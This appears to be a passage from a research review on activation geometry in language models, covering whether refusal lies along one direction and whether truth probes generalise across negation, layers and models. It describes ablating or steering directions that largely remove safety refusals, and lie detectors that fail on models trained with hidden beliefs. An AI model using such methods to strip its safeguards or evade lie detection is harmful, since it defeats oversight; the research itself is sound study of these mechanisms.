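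The effect of the harmfulness direction is hard to attribute to promoting refusal words, because that would have pushed the answer towards "No". The evidence about the refusal direction is weaker. If that direction both changed the model's judgement of harm and promoted the word "No", the second effect could hide the first. The experiment therefore shows that the two vectors have different effects, but not that the refusal direction leaves the judgement of harm unchanged.

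*There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models than a Single Direction* (Joad, Hawasly and colleagues, 2026) reports a contrasting result from Gemma-2-9B. It derives a vector for needless refusals by comparing harmless requests the model refused with harmless requests it answered. If the usual vector represented refusal as such, the two vectors should be similar, since only the response differs in this comparison. Their average cosine was about 0.10. Noise doesn't explain the low value, because repeated estimates of the needless-refusal vector had a cosine of 0.77 with one another. On a separate set of requests, the cosine between the needless-refusal vector and the usual vector was higher, at 0.39.

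Joad and colleagues conclude that the usual difference-in-means vector reflects the contrast between harmful and harmless requests more than refusal in general. But they took their activations from the template, where Zhao and colleagues had found that refusal mattered more than content. The two studies used different models and measures, and neither shows how much of the vector represents harm in models it did not examine.

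### Eleven kinds of refusal

Chat models also decline requests that aren't harmful. Joad and colleagues estimated a separate refusal direction for each of 11 categories of request in Gemma-2-9B, Llama-3-8B and Qwen-7B. Six categories concern safety or policy, including hate speech, help with crimes and unqualified professional advice. The other five are incomplete requests, requests for something impossible to determine, requests beyond the model's abilities, requests that treat the model as a person, and harmless requests that it refuses by mistake. They estimated each direction from 32 requests in its category and 32 harmless ones.

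In Gemma, refusal directions from different categories typically had cosines of 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular. Repeating the estimate within a category with other requests gave cosines averaging at least 0.95, so the differences between categories are not sampling error. These differences may partly reflect topic, because the categories differ in subject matter as well as in the reason for refusing.

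Steering along these different vectors had similar effects. The test set contained 200 requests, chosen so that each unmodified model refused half of the harmful ones and half of the harmless ones. In 31 of the 33 combinations of model and direction, steering made the model refuse at least 88% of harmful requests and 85% of harmless ones. Both exceptions involved the direction for incomplete requests, which had almost no effect on the refusal rate in Qwen. The similarity is partly a ceiling effect, since models that refuse nearly everything cannot differ much. At lower strengths, the directions for non-safety categories increased refusals somewhat more gradually, but still did so for harmful and harmless requests together.

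The vectors had a clearer effect on the wording. Joad and colleagues steered the models on 25 harmful requests for each direction and used another language model to classify the reasons they gave. In Gemma, the direction from requests that treat the model as a person led it to cite its own limitations every time, and the direction for incomplete requests usually made it say that it had not understood. The general safety direction always led to safety reasons. Llama's reasons matched the directions less closely, and it often gave safety reasons even when steered with a non-safety direction.

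Ablating most single-category directions reversed few of the refusals in a mixed set of requests. The share reversed ranged from 0 to 14% in Gemma, 14 to 39% in Llama, and 1 to 74% in Qwen. Ablating a direction estimated from all 11 categories together reversed 81% in Gemma, 70% in Llama, and 87% in Qwen.

Simple geometry could produce this combination of results. Suppose that later layers respond to one vector u, and that each category's direction r has a cosine of c with u but otherwise points somewhere of its own. Two such directions then have a cosine of c² with each other, so values near 0.5 imply that c is about 0.7. Steering with a r pushes the activation by ac along u, and a larger a can make up for a smaller c. Ablation has no strength to increase. If it removes r from an activation equal to u, the component left along u is

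uᵀ(u − r rᵀu) = 1 − c²

which is 51% for c = 0.7. Averaging 11 such directions cancels much of what is particular to each. The average has a cosine of about 0.96 with u, and ablating it leaves only 9%. Real models are no doubt more complicated, but the calculation shows that low cosines, similar steering and weak ablation are all compatible with a single shared signal.

Sparse autoencoders, networks that express each activation as a sum of a few components from a large learned set, provide more direct evidence that different kinds of refusal have a shared part. Joad and colleagues found some components active in many kinds of refusal and others active only with a particular style or subject. Steering with the refusal-related components again increased refusals of both harmful and harmless requests, while steering with randomly chosen components had much weaker effects.

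Some of the ablation results remain puzzling. Joad and colleagues report that removing the general safety direction suppresses most safety refusals and leaves many other refusals in place, yet in the mixed set it reversed only 2 to 14% of refusals, depending on the model. For Llama-3 8B, they took the direction from the same layer and token that Arditi and colleagues had selected. In Arditi and colleagues' experiments, ablating the direction found there had almost eliminated refusals of JailbreakBench requests. The mixture of categories and the smaller training sample may explain part of the difference.

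### Refusing for lack of knowledge

To compare kinds of refusal without differences in topic, Son, Kim and colleagues (2026) built 213 sets of four closely matched requests for *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals*. One request in each set asks about something the model can't know, often because it is fictional, and another asks for something unsafe or private. The other two are nearly identical to these but have an acceptable answer. A template might ask for an invented person's phone number in one request and a real private individual's in another.

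The researchers studied Llama-3-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B, along with a version of each that they had trained further on both kinds of refusal. They kept only sets of four requests in which all six models refused the two they should refuse and answered the other two. For each kind of refusal, they subtracted the mean activation for the answerable requests from the mean for the refused ones. The two resulting directions had a cosine similarity between 0.70 and 0.79 at the layer where they agreed most. The similarity was no higher in the further-trained versions than in the originals.

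Son and colleagues also measured how much of each direction lies along the line halfway between the two, and found 0.92 to 0.95. This gives no information beyond the cosine, because for two unit vectors with a cosine of c the value is always √((1 + c)/2), which is 0.71 even when the vectors are perpendicular.

Son and colleagues trained a probe to separate unsafe requests from their acceptable versions, and it also separated unanswerable requests from theirs with 80 to 86% accuracy. A probe trained on unanswerable requests was only 58 to 63% accurate on unsafe ones, where guessing would give 50%. Son and colleagues infer that the safety direction captures more of the signal common to both kinds of refusal. The probe trained on unanswerable requests may instead rely on cues such as an unfamiliar name, which would explain why it was very accurate on those requests but of little use on unsafe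 ones. The two kinds of refusal also became more distinct in the upper layers.

These cosines are higher than most of those between the 11 categories, which suggests that mismatched topics had lowered the earlier figures. But matching the topics may also have raised the new figures. Many of the topics are sensitive, including personal data and cybersecurity abuse, so the model may treat a request for an invented person's phone number partly as a breach of privacy. Refusals of clearly harmless questions that the model can't answer might be less similar to safety refusals.

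### What remains of the single-direction claim

The claim is best supported for safety refusals. In all 13 original models, removing one estimated vector greatly reduced refusals of harmful requests that had not been used to estimate or choose it. Results were similar in newer Llama and Qwen models, and random vectors did not match them in all but the smallest, so chance or general damage is an unlikely explanation. Arditi and colleagues describe their work as an existence proof, which is a weaker claim than the word "single" in their title suggests.

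Adding the refusal direction also does not always make a model refuse. Zhong and Li estimated a separate direction for a compliant persona, from prompts that told the model whether to act compliantly. Steering Llama-3.1-8B along it reduced refusals of 313 harmful requests from 97% to 2%, although more than half of the resulting answers were incoherent or only partly compliant. The persona direction had a cosine of −0.18 with the refusal direction, so it was not simply the reverse. Adding the refusal direction in an early layer restored almost no refusals, and adding it in later layers restored only some. Removing the persona component in a later layer brought the refusal rate back to 97%, whereas removing a random component had no effect. A model can therefore contain a refusal signal while another part of its activation prevents that signal from affecting the answer. The same interventions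 had weaker effects in Qwen2.5-7B.

Other kinds of refusal share some of this signal but also have their own directions. The vector computed from harmful and harmless requests reflects both the content of the requests and the model's response to them, in unknown proportions that may differ between models even when the requests and procedure are the same. To test whether two models' vectors represent the same concept, researchers would also need harmful requests that each model answers and harmless ones that it refuses. Few of the studies that re-estimate the direction include such requests.

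## Truth probes trained separately in many models

Researchers can check a refusal direction by seeing whether the model refuses. The usual evidence for a truth direction is a probe that labels statements correctly, but in a space with thousands of dimensions, a probe can do that using features unrelated to truth. Much of the work on truth directions has therefore gone into deciding when a probe's accuracy is evidence that its direction represents truth.

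### What a successful probe has to show

Take n statements and write their activations as the rows of a matrix X with 4,096 columns. Suppose that n is at most 4,096 and that the points are in general position, which here means that no row is a combination of the others. Then the equation

Xw = y

has a solution w for every possible list y of labels +1 and −1. The resulting probe gives each statement exactly the score its label requires, whether the labels record truth or coin tosses. The six sets of affirmative statements that Bürger and colleagues used contain between 164 and 1,496 statements each and 3,167 altogether, still fewer than the 4,096 coordinates of Llama-3-8B. Larger training sets help only gradually, since a hyperplane through the origin can separate half of all possible labellings of 8,192 points. Perfect separation of the training data therefore proves nothing.

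Held-out statements are a better test, because a probe fitted to arbitrary labels can't predict the labels of new statements. Shuffling the training labels, as in some of the refusal studies, should bring accuracy on new statements down to chance. In a related control, Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025, *Probing the Geometry of Truth*) kept the labels but replaced the parameters of Llama-3.1-8B with random ones. They trained four kinds of probe on 70% of a set of statements about animals and tested them on the rest. The probes had an AUROC of 0.50 to 0.58 with the random parameters and 1.0 with the real ones. The set is small enough that 0.58 is within sampling error of chance. The control shows that the probes use information the model learned in training, but not that this information is about truth.

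A probe can also do well on new statements of the same kind by tracking something that accompanies truth. In the statements about cities that Marks and Tegmark wrote, truth has a correlation of 0.85 with the log-probability that LLaMA-2-70B assigns to the text, so a probe for plausible text would look like a truth probe. Testing the probe on other topics and sentence forms can reveal this problem. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, adopt three conditions for a pattern of activations to represent truth. The pattern must carry information about truth, which is the only condition that classification accuracy tests. The model must also use the pattern, and the pattern must be capable of being wrong.

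### Transfer and interventions in LLaMA-2

Truth probes already had a reputation for failing on unfamiliar kinds of statement when Marks and Tegmark published their study in October 2023. They studied LLaMA-2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, using statements simple enough that the models could very likely classify them correctly. The statements gave the locations of cities, translated Spanish words or compared two numbers, as in "Sixty-one is larger than seventy-four", and some sets added "not", "and" or "or". For the false statements about cities, they sampled countries at the same rate as in the true ones, so that a name such as "China" didn't indicate whether a statement was true. They also tested the probes on three less tidy collections from earlier work.

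Marks and Tegmark trained logistic probes, difference-in-means probes and an unsupervised kind called contrast-consistent search (CCS). In the two larger models, the probes transferred well between very different datasets. After training on number comparisons with both "larger than" and "smaller than", all three kinds classified statements about Spanish translations as true or false with more than 95% accuracy. Probes for the 7B model transferred less well.

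Plots of the activations suggest why model size might matter. In the 7B model, number comparisons clustered by surface features, such as containing the word "eighty". In the 13B model, true and false comparisons separated, but in opposite directions for "larger than" and "smaller than", as one would expect if the main feature were whether the first number exceeds the second. In the 70B model, true and false comparisons separated along the same direction for both phrasings.

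In their steering test on Spanish vocabulary, Marks and Tegmark used directions from several sets of statements and tried to change the model's verdict both ways. They scaled each direction so that, by the probe's own measure, it turned the average false statement into the average true one. The difference-in-means directions had these effects, where 100% means that the verdict moved all the way to the model's usual verdict on the opposite kind of statement:

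| Data used for the direction | 13B, false to true | 13B, true to false | 70B, false to true | 70B, true to false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 77% | 90% | 58% | 89% |
| Cities and their negations | 85% | 97% | 81% | 95% |
| "Larger than" | 71% | 79% | 67% | 101% |
| "Larger than" and "smaller than" | 26% | 53% | 66% | 103% |
| Likely and unlikely nonfactual text | 70% | 54% | 68% | 27% |

The last row is the control for plausibility. In the 70B model, it does much worse than the truth directions at making true statements look false. This is the clearest sign in these data that the truth directions contain more than plausibility. In the 13B model, the control does better than one of the truth directions in both tasks, but the Spanish test statements favoured it because their truth and probability had a correlation of 0.95.

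More accurate probes also did not always have stronger effects. Adding "smaller than" to the training data made the 13B probe more accurate on the Spanish statements but reduced its effect on false ones from 71% to 26%. Marks and Tegmark call this surprising and do not explain it.

### The problem of negation

Levinstein and Herrmann's objection, published a few months earlier, concerned probes by Azaria and Mitchell. These small neural networks can draw curved boundaries between classes, and they had classified statements on new topics well. Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt them for the 30B version of the first LLaMA, using the last, fourth-last and eighth-last layers. A probe trained on other topics classified scientific facts with 81–83% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 37–41% on negated versions such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun". For statements about companies, negation reduced accuracy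 from 72–77% to 43–56%.

An accuracy of 37% is below the roughly 50% expected from a probe that had learned nothing relevant, so these probes must have relied on a feature whose relation to truth reverses under negation. Close association between words would be such a feature, because "earth" goes with "orbits the sun" in both the plain and the negated sentence, but only the plain one is true.

Levinstein and Herrmann then added negated statements from one topic to the training data and tested the probes on negated statements from the other. Accuracy rose only to between 53 and 63%. They concluded that the probes were probably not finding a representation of truth. That conclusion may be too strong, because in the version tested on scientific facts, negations made up only about 3% of the training statements (550 of roughly 16,600), so a probe could ignore them with little effect on its training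 accuracy.

CCS did no better in their experiments. It trains a probe without labels, by favouring confident scores that add up to 1 for a statement and its negation. Their probes met these requirements almost perfectly but were only 50 to 57% accurate. In the last layer, the average score was 0.97 for affirmative sentences and 0.04 for negated ones, so the probe had only learned to recognise negation.

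Levinstein and Herrmann also make a conceptual objection that would remain even if probes handled negation perfectly. Researchers have to label the training statements, so they can only use clear and settled facts. On such facts, many properties coincide with truth, such as being true and commonly believed, or true and easy to verify online. Logical consistency can't isolate truth either, because the probability that a statement is both true and commonly believed, plus the probability that it is false or not commonly believed, also adds up to 1. Marks and Tegmark accept that their own data can't separate truth from "commonly believed" or "verifiable".

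### Two truth directions in one plane

Bürger and colleagues offer an explanation for the failures on negation. They approximate the activation a of a statement as

a ≈ μ + τ t_G + τ p t_P

Here μ is the mean activation of the set the statement belongs to (one topic, either affirmative or negated), τ is +1 for true statements and −1 for false ones, and p is +1 for affirmative statements and −1 for negated ones. t_G is a general truth direction, which points from false to true for both affirmative and negated statements. t_P depends on polarity, pointing from false to true for affirmative statements and from true to false for negated ones. Least squares on labelled statements gives both vectors at once.

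An example with four statements shows how this works. It uses the invented values t_G = (3, 0) and t_P = (0, 4) and subtracts μ from every activation.

| Statement | τ | p | Activation | Score along t_G | Score along (0.6, 0.8) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | +1 | +1 | (3, 4) | 3 | 5 |
| Paris is in Japan | −1 | +1 | (−3, −4) | −3 | −5 |
| Paris is not in Japan | +1 | −1 | (3, −4) | 3 | −1.4 |
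| Paris is not in France | −1 | −1 | (−3, 4) | −3 | 1.4 |

With only the two affirmative statements, the difference in means is (6, 8), which normalizes to the direction (0.6, 0.8). This direction separates the affirmative statements perfectly but misclassifies both negated ones. With all four statements, a researcher can take half the difference between true and false for each polarity, which gives (3, 4) for the affirmative pair and (3, −4) for the negated pair. The average of these vectors is t_G, and half their difference is t_P.

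The same calculation works in any number of dimensions. The difference-in-means from affirmative statements points along t_G + t_P, and the difference between true and false negated statements points along t_G − t_P. How well the first vector does on negated statements depends on the sign of

(t_G + t_P)ᵀ(t_G − t_P) = |t_G|² − |t_P|²

If t_G is longer than t_P, the affirmative direction also ranks true negated statements above false ones on average. If the two are equally long, it does no better than chance on negated statements, and if t_P is longer, it ranks the false ones higher on average. Levinstein and Herrmann found accuracies below 50%, which are consistent with a longer t_P, but their probes were nonlinear, so the formula is only a rough guide to their results.

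Bürger and colleagues tested the decomposition mainly in Llama-3-8B-Instruct, leaving out one topic each time they fitted the vectors. The AUROC on the left-out topic along t_G was close to 1 for both affirmative and negated statements. Along t_P, it was close to 1 for affirmative statements and close to 0 for negated ones. They also averaged the activations of true statements and of false statements separately within each set, which leaves mainly the variation related to truth. Two dimensions accounted for more than 60% of that variation, but only about 10% of the variation in the raw activations.

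Some features that correlate with truth lie outside the plane. After Bürger and colleagues removed the plane from the activations, a new probe could still separate true from false statements about cities, but a probe trained on statements about cities and their negations no longer worked on other topics. Each topic apparently has its own features that correlate with truth, which is a reason to balance topics in the training data. Bürger and colleagues claim only that the truth subspace has at least two dimensions.

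They found a similar plane in five more models: the base version of Llama-3-8B, LLaMA-2-13B-chat, Mistral-7B-Instruct, Gemma-7B-Instruct and Gemma-2-27B-Instruct. For each model, they fitted new vectors at the layer where true and false statements were furthest apart relative to the spread within each class. The choice of layer matters because the relative strength of t_G and t_P changes with depth, according to Poulis and colleagues.

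The result for the base model indicates that a model can acquire this structure without chat training. In *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025) suggest that this happens because true statements tend to appear near other true statements in training text, and false ones near other false ones. Recognising which kind of text it is therefore helps a model predict what comes next. They built a one-layer transformer that first memorised individual facts and then, much more slowly, learned to separate true from false linearly. If the mechanism also operates in full-sized models, it would push separately trained models towards developing a truth direction, but it would not make their vectors point the same way.

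The classifier that Bürger and colleagues built from t_G also uses a direction for polarity, since affirmative and negated statements need slightly different thresholds. It was 94% accurate on unseen topics. An ordinary logistic probe trained on the same mixture of affirmative and negated statements reached 95%, and a difference-in-means probe reached 92%, so the mixture seems to matter more here than the special method. Some of the remaining errors come from the threshold rather than the direction. The classifier's roughly 200 errors on statements about cities were all false statements labeled true, yet t_G ranked every true statement above every false one, so accuracy can fall in a new setting while the AUROC stays at 1.

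Bürger and colleagues' classifier outperformed the logistic probe by a larger margin on lies told in role-play. They had Llama-3-8B-Instruct play characters such as an estate agent selling a house with hidden termites, and sorted its replies by hand. On the 104 replies that were clearly honest or clearly lies, the classifier was 94% accurate and the logistic probe 79%. The model mostly lied when the scenario gave it an incentive and mostly told the truth otherwise, so a probe could score well by detecting the incentive rather than the lie. The classifier correctly identified 82% of the honest replies given under an incentive, but there were only six such replies.

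### Models without a consistent truth direction

Bao and colleagues attribute probes' failures on negated statements mainly to the model. They compared the base and chat versions of Llama-2-7B, Llama-2-13B, Llama-3.1-8B and Llama-3.1-70B. For each of six topics, they trained probes on affirmative statements and tested them on the negations of the same statements, so that only the grammar changed. They counted a topic as a success if the AUROC was above 0.5.

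| Model | Topics on which probes transferred to negations |
|---|---|
| Llama-2-7B, base and chat | 0 of 6 |
| Llama-2-13B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, base and chat | 4 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, base | 5 of 6 |
| Llama-3.1-70B, chat | 6 of 6 |

From Llama-2-13B-Chat onwards, the four kinds of probe differed very little, which supports their view that the model matters more than the method. They conclude that only more capable models have a consistent truth direction. Marks and Tegmark's plots are consistent with this, since the two kinds of number comparison line up only in the largest model.

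The success criterion is very lenient, since an AUROC of 0.51 would pass even though a probe that weak is useless in practice. In the decomposition, an AUROC above 0.5 roughly means that t_G is longer than t_P at the layer tested. A failure means that t_P dominates there, but the model may still have a general truth direction that a probe would find if its training data included negated statements. Bürger and colleagues found one in LLaMA-2-13B-chat, which fails on two topics in this test. Bao and colleagues' test is better described as measuring how much a model's truth signal depends on grammar than as showing whether the model has a truth direction.

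The link with capability also rests on a narrow sample. All eight checkpoints come from Meta, and the more capable ones are mostly both larger and newer, so the comparison can't separate the effects of size and recency. Bürger and colleagues report a general truth direction in Gemma-7B, which is evidence against a simple size threshold, although their test was easier because they trained on both affirmative and negated statements. Bao and colleagues did not test LLaMA 30B, the model in which Levinstein and Herrmann found their failures.

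### How the evidence compares with that for refusal

| Study | Models | Developers | Behaviour changed? | Main failures reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arditi and colleagues (refusal) | 13 | 4 | Yes, in all 13 | Weak effect of addition in some models |
| Marks and Tegmark | 3 | 1 | Yes, in 2 | Poorer transfer in the 7B model |
| Levinstein and Herrmann | 1 | 1 | No | Below chance on many negations |
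| Bürger and colleagues | 6 | 3 | No | Thresholds that do not transfer |
| Bao and colleagues | 8 | 1 | No | No transfer to negations in two models |

The causal evidence for truth directions is much more limited. It includes the two LLaMA-2 models and the three chat models that Sadeghi and Becker steered along truthfulness directions. Marks and Tegmark added and subtracted vectors but did not ablate them, so their experiments can't show that a model needs its truth direction to judge statements. Bürger and colleagues leave interventions on their plane to future work, and Bao and colleagues list the lack of a causal test as a limitation.

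Studies of truth report more failures than studies of refusal, partly because their tests are harder. Arditi and colleagues searched many candidate vectors for one that changed refusals, then tested it on similar requests. Truth researchers have often tested a direction on statements built differently from those used to find it, and negation alone made many probes fail. Truth probe failures are also harder to interpret. A refusal is visible in the model's answer, but truth labels come from the researchers, so a probe may fail because the model doesn't know the fact, because the probe was trained on the wrong layer, or because its training data favoured some other feature. Liu and colleagues addressed the last possibility by training probes on more than 40 datasets.

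Recent work covers many more models but tests for something somewhat different, whether the model's own answer is a lie. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, evaluated two kinds of activation probe and two other detectors on 31 open-weight models with between 2 billion and a trillion parameters. When prompts told the models to lie, all four detectors worked better in more capable models, which matches the trend in the Llama checkpoints. The activation probes did much worse on 13 models that had been further trained to have hidden beliefs. A judge that read the models' written reasoning remained fairly accurate, partly because the procedure for confirming the beliefs had favoured those that show up in that reasoning.

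von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, had three models play characters with false beliefs, such as a conspiracy theorist. Many of the eight earlier probes they tested failed to flag the falsehoods, especially when they had to tell correct from incorrect answers given by the same character. This is close to the problem that Levinstein and Herrmann described, since in ordinary training data what is true and what the speaker would accept as true nearly always coincide. Auditors who use such probes still train them afresh for every model. The lie-detection study in *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) fits a separate probe to each of four open-weight models, then tests it on kinds of lie that were missing from its training data.

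## Sweeps over layers and token positions

The layers of one model share coordinates, so researchers can apply a vector from one layer at another. To test whether it has the same effect there, they run sweeps, which repeat the estimate at every layer and sometimes at several tokens. The results for refusal and truth seem to conflict. Removing the refusal vector from one layer at every layer stops most refusals. But when truth probes are trained on the same statements at two layers of the same model, one can label a new statement true while the other labels it false.

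### Selected layers and tokens in 13 chat models

For each of their 13 models, Arditi and colleagues report the layer and token that supplied the chosen refusal vector. They number layers from 0, and relative depth here is the layer number divided by the total number of layers.

| Model | Layer | Relative depth | Token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.8B | 15 of 24 | 0.63 | last |
| Qwen 7B | 17 of 32 | 0.53 | last |
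| Qwen 14B | 23 of 40 | 0.58 | last |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 0.78 | last |
| Yi 6B | 20 of 32 | 0.63 | fifth from last |
| Yi 34B | 37 of 60 | 0.62 | last |
| Gemma 2B | 10 of 18 | 0.56 | second from last |
| Gemma 7B | 14 of 28 | 0.50 | last |
| Llama-2 7B | 14 of 32 | 0.44 | last |
| Llama-2 13B | 26 of 40 | 0.65 | last |
| Llama-2 70B | 21 of 80 | 0.26 | last |
| Llama-3 8B | 12 of 32 | 0.38 | fifth from last |
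| Llama-3 70B | 25 of 80 | 0.31 | fifth from last |

The selected layer's median relative depth is 0.56, and eight of the 13 models lie between 0.50 and 0.65. Llama-2 70B and Qwen 72B are the extremes. Both have 80 layers, but the vector comes from layer 21 in Llama-2 70B and layer 62 in Qwen 72B. Neither a layer number nor a relative depth can therefore be safely reused for a new model. The selected layer is in the first half of the network in four of the five Llama models and in none of the other eight models. The upper end of the range partly reflects the selection rule, which excludes the last fifth of the layers (layer 64 and above in Qwen 72B).

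The table also makes the choice of layer look more definite than it is, because a neighbouring layer may have scored nearly as well in the selection test. The selected layer can also change with the prompts used. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026) swept all layers for a probe that separates safe from unsafe prompts, and repeated the search eight times, leaving out a different group of prompts each time. The chosen layer ranged from 12 to 23 in an 8B Llama model and from 27 to 45 in a 14B Qwen model, although six of the eight searches in a 32B Qwen model gave layer 43.

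The chosen layer and token position can still be similar within a model family. *Forcing a Letter Suppresses Refusal* uses layer 11 and the fifth token from the end in Llama-3.1-8B, almost the same place that Arditi and colleagues selected in Llama-3 8B. The paper uses layer 16 and the last token in Qwen3-8B.

In the Llama-3 and Yi templates, the fifth token from the end marks the close of the user's turn, immediately after the request, and the last token comes immediately before the reply. Zhao and colleagues found a contrast between these positions, so vectors from them may mix harmfulness and refusal in different proportions. This is another reason not to assume that the 13 vectors represent the same thing.

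Models that write out their reasoning before answering have many more token positions to sweep. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (2025) computes two sets of refusal directions at a series of layers, one from the template tokens after the request and the other from the average over all reasoning tokens.

### A truth probe at every layer

Poulis and colleagues trained truth probes at every layer of four chat models, Llama-3.2-3B, Llama-3.1-8B, Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. They used nine tasks with 1,000 to 2,000 statements each, half of them true, and kept 30% of the statements for testing. The six factual tasks all concern the locations of cities, so they differ in the work needed to judge a statement more than in the knowledge required. In Llama-3.1-8B, accurate truth directions appeared at these depths:

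| Task | Example | Where accurate probes appear |
|---|---|---|
| Simple fact | Paris is in France | From layer 4 |
| Negated fact | Paris is not in Australia | Early to middle layers |
| Two facts | Paris is in France and Dortmund is in Germany | Early to middle layers |
| Count over two cities | Exactly 2 of Paris and Marseille are in France | Early to middle layers |
| Count over five cities | Exactly 2 of five listed cities are in Germany | Late, and only partly accurate |
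| Two counts over six cities | Exactly 2 of six are in Germany and 1 in Greece | Late |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Late |
| Two operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Late |
| Three operations | (37 + 15) / (12 − 8) = 13 | Late |

The count over two cities behaves like the simpler tasks, probably because the model can check two facts without counting. For arithmetic, the model must first compute the result, and at layer 12 the probe for a single operation still had an AUROC of only about 0.65.

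From layer 4 onward, a probe trained on simple affirmative facts was almost perfect on new ones. At layers 4 to 10, however, its AUROC on negated facts was close to 0, which means it ranked nearly every false statement above the true ones. In the middle layers, a probe trained on the same data worked on both. Testing only affirmative statements would therefore have shown no difference between layer 7 and layer 20.

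Poulis and colleagues explain the reversal with the general and polarity-dependent truth directions that Bürger and colleagues described. At layer 7, the polarity-dependent direction t_P accounted for about 38% of the truth-related variance and the general direction t_G for about 10%. At layer 12, each accounted for about 33%, and by layer 16 t_G was ahead. A difference-in-means direction computed from affirmative statements reverses the labels of negated statements where t_P is stronger and classifies them correctly where t_G is stronger. It should therefore reverse them at layer 7, do roughly no better than chance at layer 12, and work in later layers. The results from the logistic probes roughly match this pattern.

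Layer 12 is also the layer that Bürger and colleagues analysed in a closely related Llama model. Poulis and colleagues conclude that the two-dimensional truth subspace reflects a transitional stage of the computation. Bürger and colleagues found a similar plane in five other models, but they chose the layer in each model by how well true and false statements separate, which may have led them to a similar stage each time. This separation peaks at different layers across the nine tasks, so it can't identify one best layer for truth in general.

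Levinstein and Herrmann's probes did worse than chance on many negations even near the end of the network, so depth does not account for every failure on negation. Their model was older and their probes were nonlinear, so the transition that occurs in the middle of Llama-3.1-8B may happen later or only partially in other models.

Poulis and colleagues also compared the probes from every pair of layers. For the four easier factual tasks, probes from early layers pointed in different directions, but after a sharp change in the middle of the network, probes from late layers were much more alike. Probes converged less for the harder counting tasks and arithmetic. Noise may explain some of this difference, because the training data determine a probe's direction less precisely when the probe separates the classes poorly.

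### Instructions and task difficulty

Most truth studies present the statement on its own and read the model's activations at the final full stop. Poulis and colleagues also tried prompts that asked the model to judge the statement and ended with "Answer:". In the early and middle layers, probes trained with and without the question had low cosine similarity, and were almost perpendicular for simple facts, negated facts and pairs of facts. Probes trained with differently worded questions were very similar to one another. The probes trained on bare statements lost some accuracy on arithmetic when applied to prompts with a question. Their accuracy fell sharply at particular layers for simple and negated facts, and was much lower throughout for counting tasks.

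Control prompts help to identify why prompting changes the directions. Replacing the final colon with a full stop made little difference. Keeping the question but dropping "Answer" gave directions close to those for bare statements, so the question alone does not produce the change. Putting a meaningless sentence before the statement and "Answer:" after it also changed the directions, but less than a real question did. The change seems to depend both on giving the model a judgement to make and on reading the token at which the answer is due, which would make it partly an effect of token position.

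Asking the question also made probes more general in some cases. At layer 25, a probe trained on single arithmetic operations had an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three simplest factual tasks without a question and 1.0 with one. For a probe trained on two operations, transfer was weak without a question and reached 0.96 with one. This improvement appeared in the Llama models, while in the Gemma models the counting probes benefited instead. In some tasks, however, directions became accurate later with a question than for bare statements, or never became as accurate.

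Even with the prompts, probes transferred poorly to harder tasks. A probe trained on counts over two cities had an AUROC of only 0.57 on counts over five, while a probe trained on five reached 0.82. Most of the loss came between two and three cities, and longer lists lowered the score little further. For arithmetic, even a probe trained on two operations stayed below 0.65 on three. All four models showed this limit.

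Poulis and colleagues argue that the model's inability to do the task can't explain the poor transfer to counts over five cities, because a probe trained on those counts still works. But that probe scores only 0.82, so the model itself may still misjudge many statements, and they did not measure how well the models answered. Harder statements were also longer. The results show that the probes fail on these tasks, but not whether the model judges the statements correctly where the probes fail.

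### How a direction changes with depth

Let d_l be the difference-in-means at layer l, and let Δ_l be the difference between the average outputs that layer l adds for the two classes. Because each layer adds its output to the residual stream,

d_(l+1) = d_l + Δ_l

The direction stays the same if the layer adds nothing to the residual stream that distinguishes the classes, or adds a difference only along d_l. It rotates if the layer computes something new about the classes.

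In *Geometric Evolution Maps*, Henry (2026) measured how much such directions turn between layers for 17 concepts, including formality and credibility, in 29 base models. He divided each network into segments around the layers where a concept's two classes were furthest apart. The directions at a segment's start and end had an average cosine of 0.285, whereas estimation noise alone would give about 0.97. A refusal direction is about as stable under resampling, since Joad and colleagues found a mean cosine of 0.96 between estimates from small random subsets and a reference direction at the same layer and token.

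The segments together cover the whole network, so some begin in early layers that barely represent the concept, which helps explain the low average. Henry also ignores the sign of the cosine, so a complete reversal would count as no change. Directions taken just past a segment outperformed directions from its peak in 341 of 493 cases, but other layers at a similar depth did about as well, because later layers were generally better.

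### One refusal vector removed at every layer

In Llama-3 8B, Arditi and colleagues take the refusal vector r from layer 12 and ablate it at all 32 layers, both before and after each layer's feed-forward part. The success of this method doesn't imply that refusal has the same direction throughout the network, as a small example shows.

As an invented example, suppose that at layer 12 the harmful and harmless means differ by (2, 0), so r = (1, 0). Later layers use the first coordinate, a, to add (−a, 2a) to the activation. By layer 25, the difference between the means is (2, 0) + (−2, 4) = (0, 4), which is perpendicular to r, so r is useless as a probe there. But removing r at every layer still prevents the layer 25 direction from forming, because a is then zero in both classes and the later layers add nothing that distinguishes them. The difference at layer 25 becomes (0, 0).

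Ablating the refusal direction r at every layer requires only that the refusal signal passes along r at some point before the answer, while reading a concept at layer 25 requires a vector that separates the classes at that layer. So the truth-probe sweeps and the refusal experiments don't contradict each other. They also test different things, since Poulis and colleagues did not intervene on the model.

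The selection method also helps, because Arditi and colleagues scored every candidate vector by ablating it at all layers and so chose one suited to that use.

Another experiment supports the idea that the signal passes through a narrow range of layers. Instead of ablating r everywhere, Arditi and colleagues subtracted the original difference-in-means vector only at its own layer. In Llama-3 8B this lowered the refusal rate as much as full ablation did, so later layers evidently did not rebuild the signal. But subtraction disturbed the model more. The model's loss on its own answers to harmless requests rose from 0.195 to 0.441, compared with 0.213 for ablation, because subtraction also shifts activations that contained little of r.

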